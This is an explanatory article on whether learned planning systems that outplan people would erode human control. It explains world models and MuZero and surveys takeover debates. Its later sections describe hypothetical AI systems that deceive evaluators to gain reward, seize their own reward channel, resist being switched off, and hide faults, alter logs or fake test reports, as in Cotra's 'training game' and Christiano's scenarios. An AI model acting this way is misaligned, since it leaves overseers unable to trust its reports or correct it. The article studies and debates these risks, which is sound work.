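# Human control over environments when learned planning systems outperform people

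## What control over an environment means, and how learned systems plan

A learned planning system is a computer program that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses among them, using methods it learned in training rather than hand-written rules. Some of these systems play board games, some steer machinery, and some, built on large language models, carry out long office and software projects. They match skilled people at a growing number of these tasks and are far better at a few. In this field, an environment is whatever a decision-maker acts on, such as a game, a power plant, a market, an organisation or a whole society. Researchers disagree about what happens to people's control over environments once machines plan better than people do, partly because engineers, managers and political theorists use the word "control" in different ways.

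### Setting goals and getting them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even long treatments of the danger of losing control to AI rarely define control. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goal has to be within reach, so hoping to win a lottery does not count as controlling it. Achieving the goal also has to depend on someone's actions, so humanity does not control the sunrise, which happens whatever people do.

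For example, a water agency with a single dam wants to keep the town below the dam dry, supply farms with water in summer and earn some money from the turbines. Chin and colleagues use "entity" for whoever sets the goals and "system" for whatever the entity uses to reach them. Here the entity is the agency's board, and the system includes the dam, the river gauges, the gates and the people who operate them.

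To be in control, the board must be able to set goals and change them. In a drought, it may have to give up power sales to keep drinking water in the lake. A deadlocked board, or one with a sales contract it cannot renegotiate, has lost some control even if every gate works.

The agency also needs a working control loop, which is the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Gauges report the lake level, a person or machine turns the readings into a gate setting, the gates move, and the next readings show the effect. For the deciding step, Chin and colleagues borrow a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The theorem, by Conant and Ashby, holds that a good regulator needs a model of the thing it regulates. An operator who doesn't know how fast the lake rises after rain may open the gates too late, even after reading every gauge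 correctly.

Control also requires what Ashby called requisite variety, which means having at least as many different responses as the disturbances require. If the lake is already full and the river brings in twice what the spillway can pass, no decision at the control desk will help. Information must also arrive in time, since a gauge that reports once a week is no use against a flash flood. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do. If the gates can open fully but a rule caps them at half, the agency can only use them half open.

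The last requirement is that the goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole. A gate operator with a bonus for power sold will want a high lake, because higher water drives the turbines harder, while a board worried about floods will want it lower. The board can constrain the operator with rules, but each rule also removes a response the operator might need in an emergency. This trade-off between alignment and variety arises whenever someone delegates a decision to a person or a machine.

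Control in this sense has levels. The board never operates a gate and a delivery company never steers its own trucks, yet both can achieve their goals. Whether people are in control therefore depends on which people we mean and what we are asking whether they control.

Chin and colleagues also address a more radical objection from Watson and Brezovec (2025), who argue that societies and political systems run on their own internal logic, that outsiders can only perturb them, and that control over them is a fantasy. Chin and colleagues reply that the proposed alternative, watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it, comes very close to what they mean by control. That seems right, since an agency that changes how much water farmers use by changing the price has achieved its goal without commanding anyone.

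A weaker point in the definition is that it leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. An agency that gives up on keeping the town dry and promises only to sound the sirens in time therefore meets the definition again, even though it has lost most of what mattered. Judging whether control is shrinking requires looking at the range of goals people can still achieve, as well as how often they achieve the goals they still set.

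### Control of the machine and control of the outcome

Most writing on "loss of control" in AI is about whether people can constrain, correct or switch off an AI system. Chin and colleagues distinguish this from control over the things people ultimately care about, such as a reliable supply of food. People can have either kind of control without the other.

Suppose the water agency buys planning software. It may keep a working off switch and complete logs, but find after ten years that nobody on the staff can run the dam by hand. The agency still controls the software, but switching it off risks a flood. Or the engineers may be unable to follow how the software chooses gate settings, yet still get dry streets and watered fields year after year. People can also lose control over an outcome without any machine taking it over. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that do their job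 less well because they are swamped with fake evidence made with AI.

A related idea is power, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define as "the ability to modify one's environment" in their essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025). They distinguish it from capability, which is roughly how well a system performs tasks. Software that computes perfect gate settings but only prints them on paper is highly capable, yet it has very little power. Connecting it to the gate motors would greatly increase its power without changing its capability.

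Narayanan and Kapoor use the distinction to show where they disagree with others about the risk of advanced AI. The worry is that growing capability will give AI systems more power, and that more power will lead to people losing control. Both sides expect capability to keep growing. Their opponents doubt that anyone can prevent growing capability from giving systems more power, so they try to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it, by limiting what systems can access and what they can do unchecked.

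Control depends on foresight as well as power, and planning adds that foresight. An agency that can empty its lake in a day can change more of the valley than one that needs a month, but it may be worse at getting what it wants if it cannot foresee what the water will do downstream.

### How a learned planner works

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lays out the few parts of the standard description. The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. For the dam, this means the lake level, the inflow and how wet the soil is upstream. A planner seldom sees the whole state, so it works out what the state probably is from observations such as gauge readings. An action is something the planner can do, here a gate setting. The learned model, often called a world model, takes a state and an action and gives the probability of each possible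 next state, written P(s′ | s, a). Training fits the model to records of what happened after actions taken in different states. A reward is a number that scores each step against the goal.

A planner of this kind then goes round a loop:

1. It reads the sensors and updates its estimate of the current state.
2. It generates candidate sequences of actions.
3. For each sequence, it runs the learned model forward, feeding every predicted state back in to predict the one after.
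4. It adds up the predicted rewards, plus an estimate of what the last predicted state is worth.
5. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and starts again with fresh readings.

Control engineers call the last step model predictive control. Discarding most of each plan lets the system use new readings to correct errors in its previous prediction.

The sum in the fourth step is the return. In the notation of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the return from time t is

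G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since the future is uncertain, the planner compares averages over the possible futures. The value of a state under a given way of acting is the expected return from there, V(s) = E[G | s]. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent "myopic".

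A two-week example at the dam shows why this matters. Suppose the lake is full and there is a one-in-five chance of a big storm next week. This week the agency can hold the water and supply every farm (reward 10), or spill some of it and leave the farms a little short (reward 6). Next week it delivers what the lake allows. A storm would only refill a lowered lake, but it would cause a flood if the lake were full, and the damage would subtract 40 from the reward.

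| This week | Reward now | Next week, storm (20%) | Next week, dry (80%) | Expected return, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the water | 10 | −40 | 10 | 10 + (−8 + 8) = 10 |
| Lower the lake | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 + (2 + 4.8) = 12.8 |

Lowering the lake is worse than holding the water this week but better over two weeks. A planner with γ below about 0.59 would hold the water. A planner would also hold it if its model wrongly put the chance of a storm at 10% instead of 20%. Even with correct arithmetic, it would then value holding at 15 and lowering at 12.4, and clearly favor the wrong move.

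Planning two weeks with one real choice is easy, but with two options a week, a year has about 4.5 quadrillion possible sequences, too many for a computer to check one by one. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program that learns where to search. It has three trained components. The first turns observations into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third takes an internal state and estimates which moves are promising and how good the position is. The search focuses on the promising moves and uses the value estimate instead of playing every line to the end, so 800 simulated steps were enough to choose a move in Go.

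MuZero plans with a model it has learned, without being given the rules of the games as a simulator. The model's internal states only have to be useful for predicting rewards, values and moves, and need not resemble a board. Training also moves the program's quick estimate of promising moves towards the results of the full search, so it can choose well with less planning. After training, it played Atari games well even with a single simulation per move.

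The benefit of extra search depends on the model. In Go, MuZero benefited from about ten seconds of search per move, after training with about a tenth of a second. On the Atari games, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect the learned model was less accurate there.

Some systems have no explicit model and no search. They map situations straight to actions, which raises the question of whether they count as planners at all. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that, under certain conditions, the difference is smaller than it looks. Take any agent that can reach a wide range of goals made up of up to n sub-goals in order, and that fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent. By giving it either-or goals and watching which branch it goes for, one can work out the environment's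 transition probabilities from its choices alone. For a transition of probability P the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens 20% of the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.30 at five sub-goals, which is too loose to be useful. It falls to 0.09 at 50 sub-goals and 0.03 at 500. An agent that succeeds at long plans must therefore contain an accurate model, whether or not its designers intended it. Richens and colleagues proved that no such model can be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

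The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the environment's rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption excludes permanent damage, which is much of what people worry about at a dam. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the first assumption and extends the result to less general agents.

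### Planning with a language model

A large language model by itself only continues text. It keeps no memory from one call to the next and cannot start anything on its own. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI agents and democracy describes how developers turn it into an agent. The model serves as the "executive center", and surrounding software, called scaffolding, supplies its inputs, its means of acting, and aids such as memory, planning modules and programs that check its work.

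At the dam, the scaffolding might assemble a prompt from the agency's instructions, the agent's saved notes and the latest gauge readings. The model reasons in writing about the options, then makes a request in a fixed format, such as to run the agency's flood simulator with the gates 40% open. The scaffolding runs the simulator and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there, perhaps requesting another run at 60%, and eventually issues a gate command. Before the text grows too long for the model to take in, the agent writes the main points to a file, and the next prompt begins with that file. These notes let the agent follow a plan for weeks, which is longer than the model's own memory lasts.

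The main agent gives large jobs to sub-agents. It writes a brief, the scaffolding starts another copy of the model with that brief as its instructions, and the copy sends back a summary. One sub-agent might go through thirty years of snow records while another drafts notices to farmers. Chin and colleagues' fourth requirement applies here as it does to the gate operator with a bonus, because each brief sets a sub-goal, and a careless brief sets the wrong one.

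The parts of the textbook planner are all present in some form. The text so far serves as the state, and the tool requests are the actions. The agent searches partly by comparing options in writing and partly by using whatever simulators it can call. The learned model is harder to locate. Zhu explains that if a history is written out as task, observation, action, observation, action, then a network trained to predict what comes next has to learn both a way of acting (which action tends to follow a situation) and a world model (which observation tends to follow an action). Some developers prefer to keep the two separate, and train a second model to predict, before the agent clicks on anything, what a web page will show.

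Zhu warns that a plausible continuation can still incorrectly predict what an action would do, and that ordinary training on text does not guarantee correct predictions for unfamiliar interventions or for long horizons, meaning plans whose results arrive late.

### The kind of forecast a plan needs

A forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 20% chance of a storm next week. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event given that another occurs. A causal forecast gives the probability of an outcome if someone makes a given choice, with other causes held fixed. Conditional and causal forecasts sound alike, and confusing them can lead to bad decisions.

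Suppose the agency has records of 1,000 weeks, 200 of them stormy. The operators watch the weather, so they opened the gates early in 180 of the stormy weeks and in only 80 of the 800 quiet ones. The town flooded in 36 of the 180 stormy weeks with early opening, in 10 of the 20 stormy weeks without it, and never in a quiet week. The town therefore flooded in 36 of the 260 weeks with early opening, or 14%, and in 10 of the 740 weeks without it, or 1.4%. Both figures are correct conditional forecasts, but a planner that chose the action with the lower forecast flood rate would keep the gates shut.

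The causal forecast points to the opposite conclusion. A storm comes in one week in five whatever the agency does. If the operators always opened the gates early, the chance of a flood in any week would be a fifth of 20%, or 4%. If they never did, it would be a fifth of 50%, or 10%. Opening the gates early therefore cuts the risk by more than half. The raw figures don't show this because storms cause both the openings and the floods.

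The blogger Dynomight makes the same point in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* about a proposal to choose policies by prediction market. People with high vitamin D die less often, but they are also richer and thinner, so no one can infer from their lower death rate what taking vitamin D would do. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for a commercial forecasting tool, describes one function for how the world might turn out and another for choices the user controls.

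Planning needs the causal kind because a planner compares actions and has to know what would follow from each. A model that predicts the future without the action as an input cannot provide this because, as Zhu notes, it averages over whatever people happened to be doing in the training data. Adding the action as an input is necessary but may not be enough. A model trained on the dam's logs with the weather left out would learn the misleading 14% and 1.4%. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) audits forecasting models using simulated data with this structure.

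There are two usual ways to solve this problem. One is to record the common cause, since within stormy weeks the logged rates are 20% and 50%, which resolves the puzzle. The other is to take some actions at random, so that no common cause can influence them. Robin Hanson proposes this for prediction markets in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Experimenting was easier for MuZero, which could try its own moves millions of times and observe the results, than it is for a water agency or a government, which cannot flood a town to improve its data. Evidence of how well present systems make conditional and causal forecasts about the real world therefore bears directly on how far their skill in games carries over.

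### Three views of where this leads

The superintelligence view, as Narayanan and Kapoor call it, is that systems that plan much better than people would gain power over the environments people depend on, and that people could not take that power back. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think people working with good tools would stay in charge, because the tools add to human power and institutions can limit what any system may do alone. A third view, which Chin and colleagues trace to Kulveit and colleagues (2025), is that firms, states and individuals would hand over control one sensible-looking decision at a time, so no system would need to seize it.

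## The case that better planners would take control from people

The superintelligence view starts from a habit people already have, which is to give a decision to whoever makes it best. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, which Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote in 2024, begins with driving, where a person at the wheel may soon be a disadvantage and a rare sight. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future.) The argument extends this to every use of human judgment:

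1. AI systems become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give them most decisions, wherever competence matters.
3. The systems also make many decisions that nobody gave them, because better decision-making lets them manipulate situations.
4. Once AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. A future that people don't control is bad by human values.

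The advantage in step 1 could be speed or low cost as well as quality. People might also give control of the dam to a system that judged floods no better than the dam's engineers but did it every second for almost no money.

The first three steps are empirical. Tests can show how competent the systems are, and a firm's records can show which decisions it has handed over. Step 4 depends partly on what control means, since people can achieve their goals without making every decision themselves. Step 5 combines a value judgment with a prediction about which goals the systems will have.

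Without step 3, the argument becomes the delegation view, because the superintelligence view requires a reason to expect that systems would take over decisions nobody gave them.

### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined why systems with three properties might take control from people. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans using a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which means that the model covers the effects of gaining or losing power over people. Such a system could work out what it would do with more computers, or what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off. MuZero plans, but it lacks strategic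 awareness because its model covers only the game it is playing.

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the ones before it were true.

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
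| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, which was Carlsmith's estimate in April 2021. With low and high guesses for the premises, it ranged from roughly 1% to 40%. Carlsmith raised the estimate to over 10% in May 2022. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith put a "double-digit" probability on the technology destroying the entire future of the human species. That figure has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to power-seeking, so it isn't strictly an update of the earlier estimate.

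In 2021, Carlsmith thought it was unclear whether language models planned at all, but today's agents can follow a plan for weeks. If a reader now treats his first two premises as certain and keeps his probabilities for the other four, the conclusion has a probability of about 10%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether developers can prevent unintended power-seeking and whether people could stop it once it began.

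Carlsmith advises against relying heavily on any of these numbers. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the product of their probabilities. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, so the product leaves out some of the risk.

### Why power helps with most goals

In this argument, a system seeks power when it chooses an action because its plan predicts that the action will bring or preserve power. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid and doesn't seek power, but has a fault in its objectives that makes it send electricity to only one of its two towns in certain storms. The fault may do serious harm, but engineers can find it and fix it. The system would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted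 the engineers' attempts to remove it. Nuclear contamination is also hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would actively work against the people trying to correct it.

A planner with a faulty objective might do these things because power is useful for almost any objective. A planner with more options is more likely to have a good one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists things that would help with most goals, including staying in existence, keeping the same goals, getting smarter and acquiring resources. Carlsmith gives an early example. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to lock away a ramp before the seekers could reach it. The environment was very simple, and nobody was trying to discourage the behavior.

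One objection is that most people don't spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that whether people pursue power depends on how hard it is to get. Few people devote themselves to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the usefulness of power isn't enough to establish Carlsmith's conclusion, which also requires that many systems would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost its own. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if escape were certain, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. A slightly faulty objective isn't enough to make a system pursue power that far, since a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned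 but harmless.

Turner and colleagues tried to close the gap in 2021 with a theorem about what most possible goals would favor. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being switched off. If the values it puts on those states are shuffled at random, "off" comes out best in only a quarter of the shuffles, so most possible agents would avoid it. Thorstad replies that training doesn't shuffle values at random. Someone who meets an old woman at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, but we can't predict what a decent person will do by counting the bad options. And if designers replaced "off" with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counted sheep forever, the same method would implausibly predict that most agents would go there and stay.

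Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals. But he concluded that the claim may not predict much, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. This makes sense because an agent that is almost sure to succeed risks much less by seeking power than one that would probably fail. The argument is therefore strongest for systems far more capable than people, and much weaker for the systems that would come before them.

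### How training could produce such a system

Counting possible goals doesn't show which goals a system will have, so the view needs an account of training. Cotra gives one in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, using a fictional company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma uses reinforcement learning to train Alex on a huge variety of tasks, from programming to forecasting. People and automatic measures score the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

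Cotra makes three assumptions:

- Companies race to build the most powerful models they can.
- This kind of training, scaled up, is enough to produce models that can do frontier science on their own.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the obvious precautions against a takeover.

Alex learns a lot about the world, including how Magma trains it and what its evaluators like. The evaluators sometimes make mistakes, so on some tasks a misleading answer scores higher than an honest one. The best strategy for getting reward is then to always appear safe and to mislead people when that earns more reward. Cotra calls this playing "the training game", and it does limited damage in the lab.

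Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research. The copies change the world faster than people can follow, while people keep rewarding them based on how things appear to be going. Eventually Alex could get more reward by taking control of the rewards than by earning them. If Alex has some other goal instead, taking control would give it the freedom and resources to pursue that goal. If Magma catches and penalizes an attempt, Alex may learn to wait for a better opportunity.

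Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold. Cotra adopts the assumptions about racing and weak precautions only to work out their consequences, so the conclusion is not a forecast.

The most uncertain step in the argument is inferring a lasting motive from behavior that scores well. Training rewards what Alex does, and the same good behavior could come from a desire for reward, real concern for people, or habits with no long-term goal. Carlsmith considers whether penalizing visible power-seeking would teach systems never to consider such plans, but suspects this is difficult because the system would have to keep ignoring something useful that it understands. Researchers have begun to measure how much trained models seek reward.

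Cotra also offers an analogy, which AI Impacts quotes, for why people might not notice the problem. An eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire someone to run it. Many adults apply because the company is worth so much. Interviews, trial periods and references won't reliably reveal who cares about the child's interests, because a capable fraud can do well in all of them.

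The analogy applies to a test Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model knows what people want, which Carlsmith expected of capable systems anyway. It is weak evidence about what the model would do with real power, because an honest applicant and a fraud would give the child the same answer. But the analogy assumes that some applicants are frauds, and it isn't evidence that training produces models like them.

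### From AI power to human loss

Even if AI systems gained a great deal of power, people might not lose theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes the power to do things from power over other people. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains the power to do more things, and so do the patients. The argument that power helps with most goals is about the power to do things, so it doesn't directly follow that anyone else loses power.

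Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its good has power over the players without dominating them. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the future of civilisation, which can happen without the other two. If AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and left people in charge of the Earth, people could live well and still have almost no say in that future.

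An AI system might seek power over people to use their labor or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this requires capabilities in a "Goldilocks zone", because a system that is too weak can't control people and a far stronger one may not need their work or be threatened by them. Force would also have to work better than trade, and it may not. People would fight back, perhaps with help from other AI systems, so paying them could be cheaper and safer.

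Incapacitation doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone. A system with the goal of acquiring ever more land, energy and raw materials could leave people without enough to live on, even if they were neither a threat nor useful to it. This risk depends mostly on how broad the system's goal is. A trading system asked for advice on one stock in the next minute has little reason to take over anything, but one that pursues as much money as possible, with no end date or limits, has a reason to take whatever it can. Bales thinks it an open question whether training will produce goals that broad. Bales finds the case for human disempowerment relatively strong if Bostrom and his fellow theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky are right about future systems, but considers the arguments for their assumptions speculative.

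### The record of software so far

AI Impacts' main counterargument is that people already own software far superior to them, and it has not generally disempowered them. Chess programs can beat any human player, but their owners have not lost control of anything to them. A navigation app makes thousands of small decisions during a trip, but the user chooses the destination.

The reply is that this software lacked at least one of Carlsmith's three properties. Chess programs have no model of the world outside the board, so they can't plan to gain power over their owners. Earlier software also did only a small part of the world's work. Paul Christiano, whom AI Impacts quotes, wrote in 2014 that people would find it increasingly hard to control events directly once machines did nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines.

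But developers could continue to build software without those properties. Carlsmith says they might do so because specialised systems are often enough and because systems with those properties are dangerous. He still expects pressure to build such systems, because running a company or a military campaign seems to call for strategic planning. Developers might also assemble a strategic planner from harmless parts. One program could propose business plans, another could predict their profits, and a third could predict whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical. People could do some of these jobs themselves, but they would increasingly slow the system down as the rest of it got faster.

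It is uncertain how strong this pressure will be. Carlsmith admits that people have often predicted poorly which abilities a machine needs for a task, and that self-driving cars, for example, manage with little understanding of the wider world. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that AI systems pursuing strategies over years would have much advantage over people using more limited tools. The reply therefore shows that the good record of past software is a poor guide to how strategically aware planners would behave, but it gives no evidence that such planners would take power.

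### What would count against the view

The case would weaken if firms and armies found that narrow tools did their strategic work as well as strategically aware planners. Carlsmith's second premise would then fail, which Carlsmith says would be a substantial comfort. The case would also weaken if better planning brought little extra influence over markets or politics, since step 3 relies on superior decision-making to manipulate situations.

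Evidence about motives is harder to get, because Cotra's account predicts good behavior for as long as people are in control. Another year of polite answers and passed safety tests would be equally consistent with her account and the opposite view. A better test would give systems what looks to them like a real chance to gain power unobserved, in situations unlike their training. If capable systems consistently passed up such chances, and methods for reading their internal workings found no long-term goals behind their good behavior, Cotra's account of training would be much less plausible. It would also be less plausible if penalties reliably ended bad behavior even where the system had no reason to expect detection, because Cotra expects a system that people catch and penalize to become more careful about when it tries again.

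## The case that people with tools would stay in charge

In November 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the usual superintelligence scenario, a contest between AI systems and people, leaves out the AI systems that people would have on their side. They accepted, for the sake of argument, that someone will eventually build a system far better than people across many fields, but they doubted that it would have a decisive advantage over people who could use every other kind of AI.

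### Short-term and long-term AI

In this argument, short-term AI does work that people can judge when they receive it, such as a program or a bridge design. Long-term AI pursues strategies over years, which nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried them out. For example, choosing stocks for next week's return is a short-term goal, while raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term one. A short-term system can still act on its own, as a self-driving car does.

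The distinction is less clear than this suggests. A reader of the essay objected that mathematicians follow research programs for many years before knowing whether they will work, while many companies think mainly about the next quarter.

Barak and Edelman say that people would lose control only if two hypotheses were both true:

1. There will be a powerful AI system with long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only systems with long-term goals will be powerful.

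They direct their argument at the second. If short-term AI is about as useful as long-term AI, a country that uses only short-term AI gives up little and can compete with a long-term system built by someone else.

They illustrate this with two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains its recommendation using a measure people understand. For example, it may recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In the second, an AI chief executive chooses a whole strategy that has no short explanation, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons spread across an enormous tree of moves and replies. The firm benefits only if it follows the strategy blindly to the end.

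At the dam, an adviser might recommend lowering the lake because of a one-in-five chance of a storm, and the board could check the forecast and the cost to farmers. An AI chief executive might tell the board to sell the turbines, buy farmland and wait nine years. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that strategies like the chief executive's work in the real world, and they doubt boards would trust a machine that proposed one.

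People with tools don't automatically stay ahead of the tools, as the proponents' own footnote on chess shows. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, presumably because the people would add nothing. The proponents therefore need to explain why running a company is different from playing chess.

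### Why more skill might not produce better strategy

Barak and Edelman argue that people with tools would stay in charge because skill brings diminishing returns as the time horizon gets longer. Elaborate weather models are far better than simple ones for the next few days, but further ahead the advantage shrinks until a simple rule of thumb does as well. They expect the same of companies and countries, where large numbers of people react to each other. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, objected that wealth and technology keep growing instead of settling around an average.

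Barak and Edelman also looked for evidence in human careers, using Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. The scores are in standard deviations above the average.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
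| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |

A score of +0.85 is better than about 80% of the population, and +1.2 is better than about 88%. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, the heads of large firms would come from the top 0.1%, around +3.

Critics replied that selecting for other traits lowers the average test score of the people chosen. Suppose boards choose the best person in a thousand by some overall measure of suitability, which includes drive, contacts and luck. If test scores have a correlation of only 0.25 with that measure, the people chosen will average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on the test. The Swedish figures therefore suggest that test ability plays a modest part in who gets the job, but they are much weaker evidence of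 how a firm would do under someone with far more ability. The scores also rise with firm size, as one would expect if ability helped.

Edelman later conceded that this might be the weakest point in the essay. But he added that even if a cleverer chief executive would do better, advice from short-term AI might provide the same benefit.

Barak and Edelman also suggested that developers could extract the useful parts of a long-term system and leave its goals behind. Their example was Stockfish, a chess program that borrowed ideas from AlphaZero and later beat programs trained the way AlphaZero was. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, did not think this counted as extraction, and Edelman agreed that extraction would probably be extremely hard.

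Their point about verification is stronger. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics though discovering it took several scientific revolutions. People could therefore use plans they would never have thought of, as long as the system can lay out its reasoning in a form they can check. This works well for a proof or a program but badly for a ten-year strategy, which is long-term because it can't be checked early.

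### What training rewards

The other claims in the essay are about training. In reinforcement learning, a system may receive a reward only after a long series of actions. If every step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through H steps is

(1 − p)^H

A system with a 5% chance of failing at each step finishes 10-step tasks about 60% of the time but 100-step tasks only 0.6% of the time, so on the longer tasks it almost never receives a reward to learn from. AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try another move, which a company or a water agency cannot do.

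Barak and Edelman concluded that developers would train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and argued that a long-term goal would consistently emerge from such training only if it were connected with the short-term objective. Their example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in human writing. A model that maximised its total score over a long text it was writing could write "blah" ten times, take the low scores, and then score almost perfectly forever, because the next "blah" would be easy to predict. GPT-3 doesn't do this because its training scored each prediction separately.

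They apply the same reasoning to an AI programmer that, once in use, also writes the tests for its later work. It could accept a low score for writing one faulty test, then do well without effort from then on. They consider this worry unfounded if training rewarded each task separately.

They also expected limits on self-improvement. A system's performance depends on how much data and computation go into it, so it could not get better forever just by rewriting its own code. Christiano replied that research keeps reducing the computation needed. His conservative guess was that doubling the research effort would cut it by a factor of four.

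### How short tasks could lead to long-term goals

Christiano accepted much of the essay. He agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined work, and that deliberately building narrow systems could delay the danger significantly, though not indefinitely. He put the risk of AI takeover at around 10% to 20%. But he thought Barak and Edelman had considered only one source of long-term goals, developers who want long-term planning, and he described two ways such goals could arise by accident.

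One scenario starts with cheating on short tasks. A firm can train an AI programmer by reading its code and explanations, or by running the code and seeing what users say in the first hour. Running the code is usually more informative, so competition pushes firms to do it. But this also rewards the system for hiding faults, altering logs or faking user reports. When the firm discovers the cheating weeks later, it may label those cases as bad and train on them. The system may then learn not to cheat, or it may learn to avoid only the cheating that the firm would later catch. In the second case, the firm has trained a system for one-hour tasks whose goals extend to what people will discover a month later.

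Christiano made a "wild guess" of 40% that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022. Edelman doubted that firms would let this happen. He argued that a cheating AI system would hurt the firm using it, much as shoddy accounting does, and he expected at least some of the cheating to come to light. Christiano agreed that some would, but feared that firms would train away each visible problem because this is quick and cheap. The disagreement is partly about who would bear the damage, since firms have a strong reason to solve a problem that hurts their own business but a much weaker one if it mostly hurts others.

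Researchers have since turned the short-horizon idea into a training method called MONA, which David Lindner described on the podcast AXRP (2025). An overseer scores each step by judging where it is likely to lead, and the system learns to do well on that step alone. The system therefore gains nothing from preparing to tamper with later rewards. Lindner said the method does not prevent all bad behavior, since the system can still seek approval by bad means within a single step. The method also seems likely to lose some of the benefit of running code and seeing what happens, because the overseer has to judge each step before its results are known.

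In Christiano's other scenario, a system has picked up some long-term goal during training. It has a reason to score well on every short task, because a low score would lead training to change that goal. As with Cotra's Alex, almost any long-term goal would produce the same good behavior. Christiano estimated about a 25% chance that this becomes a serious problem and resists simple fixes.

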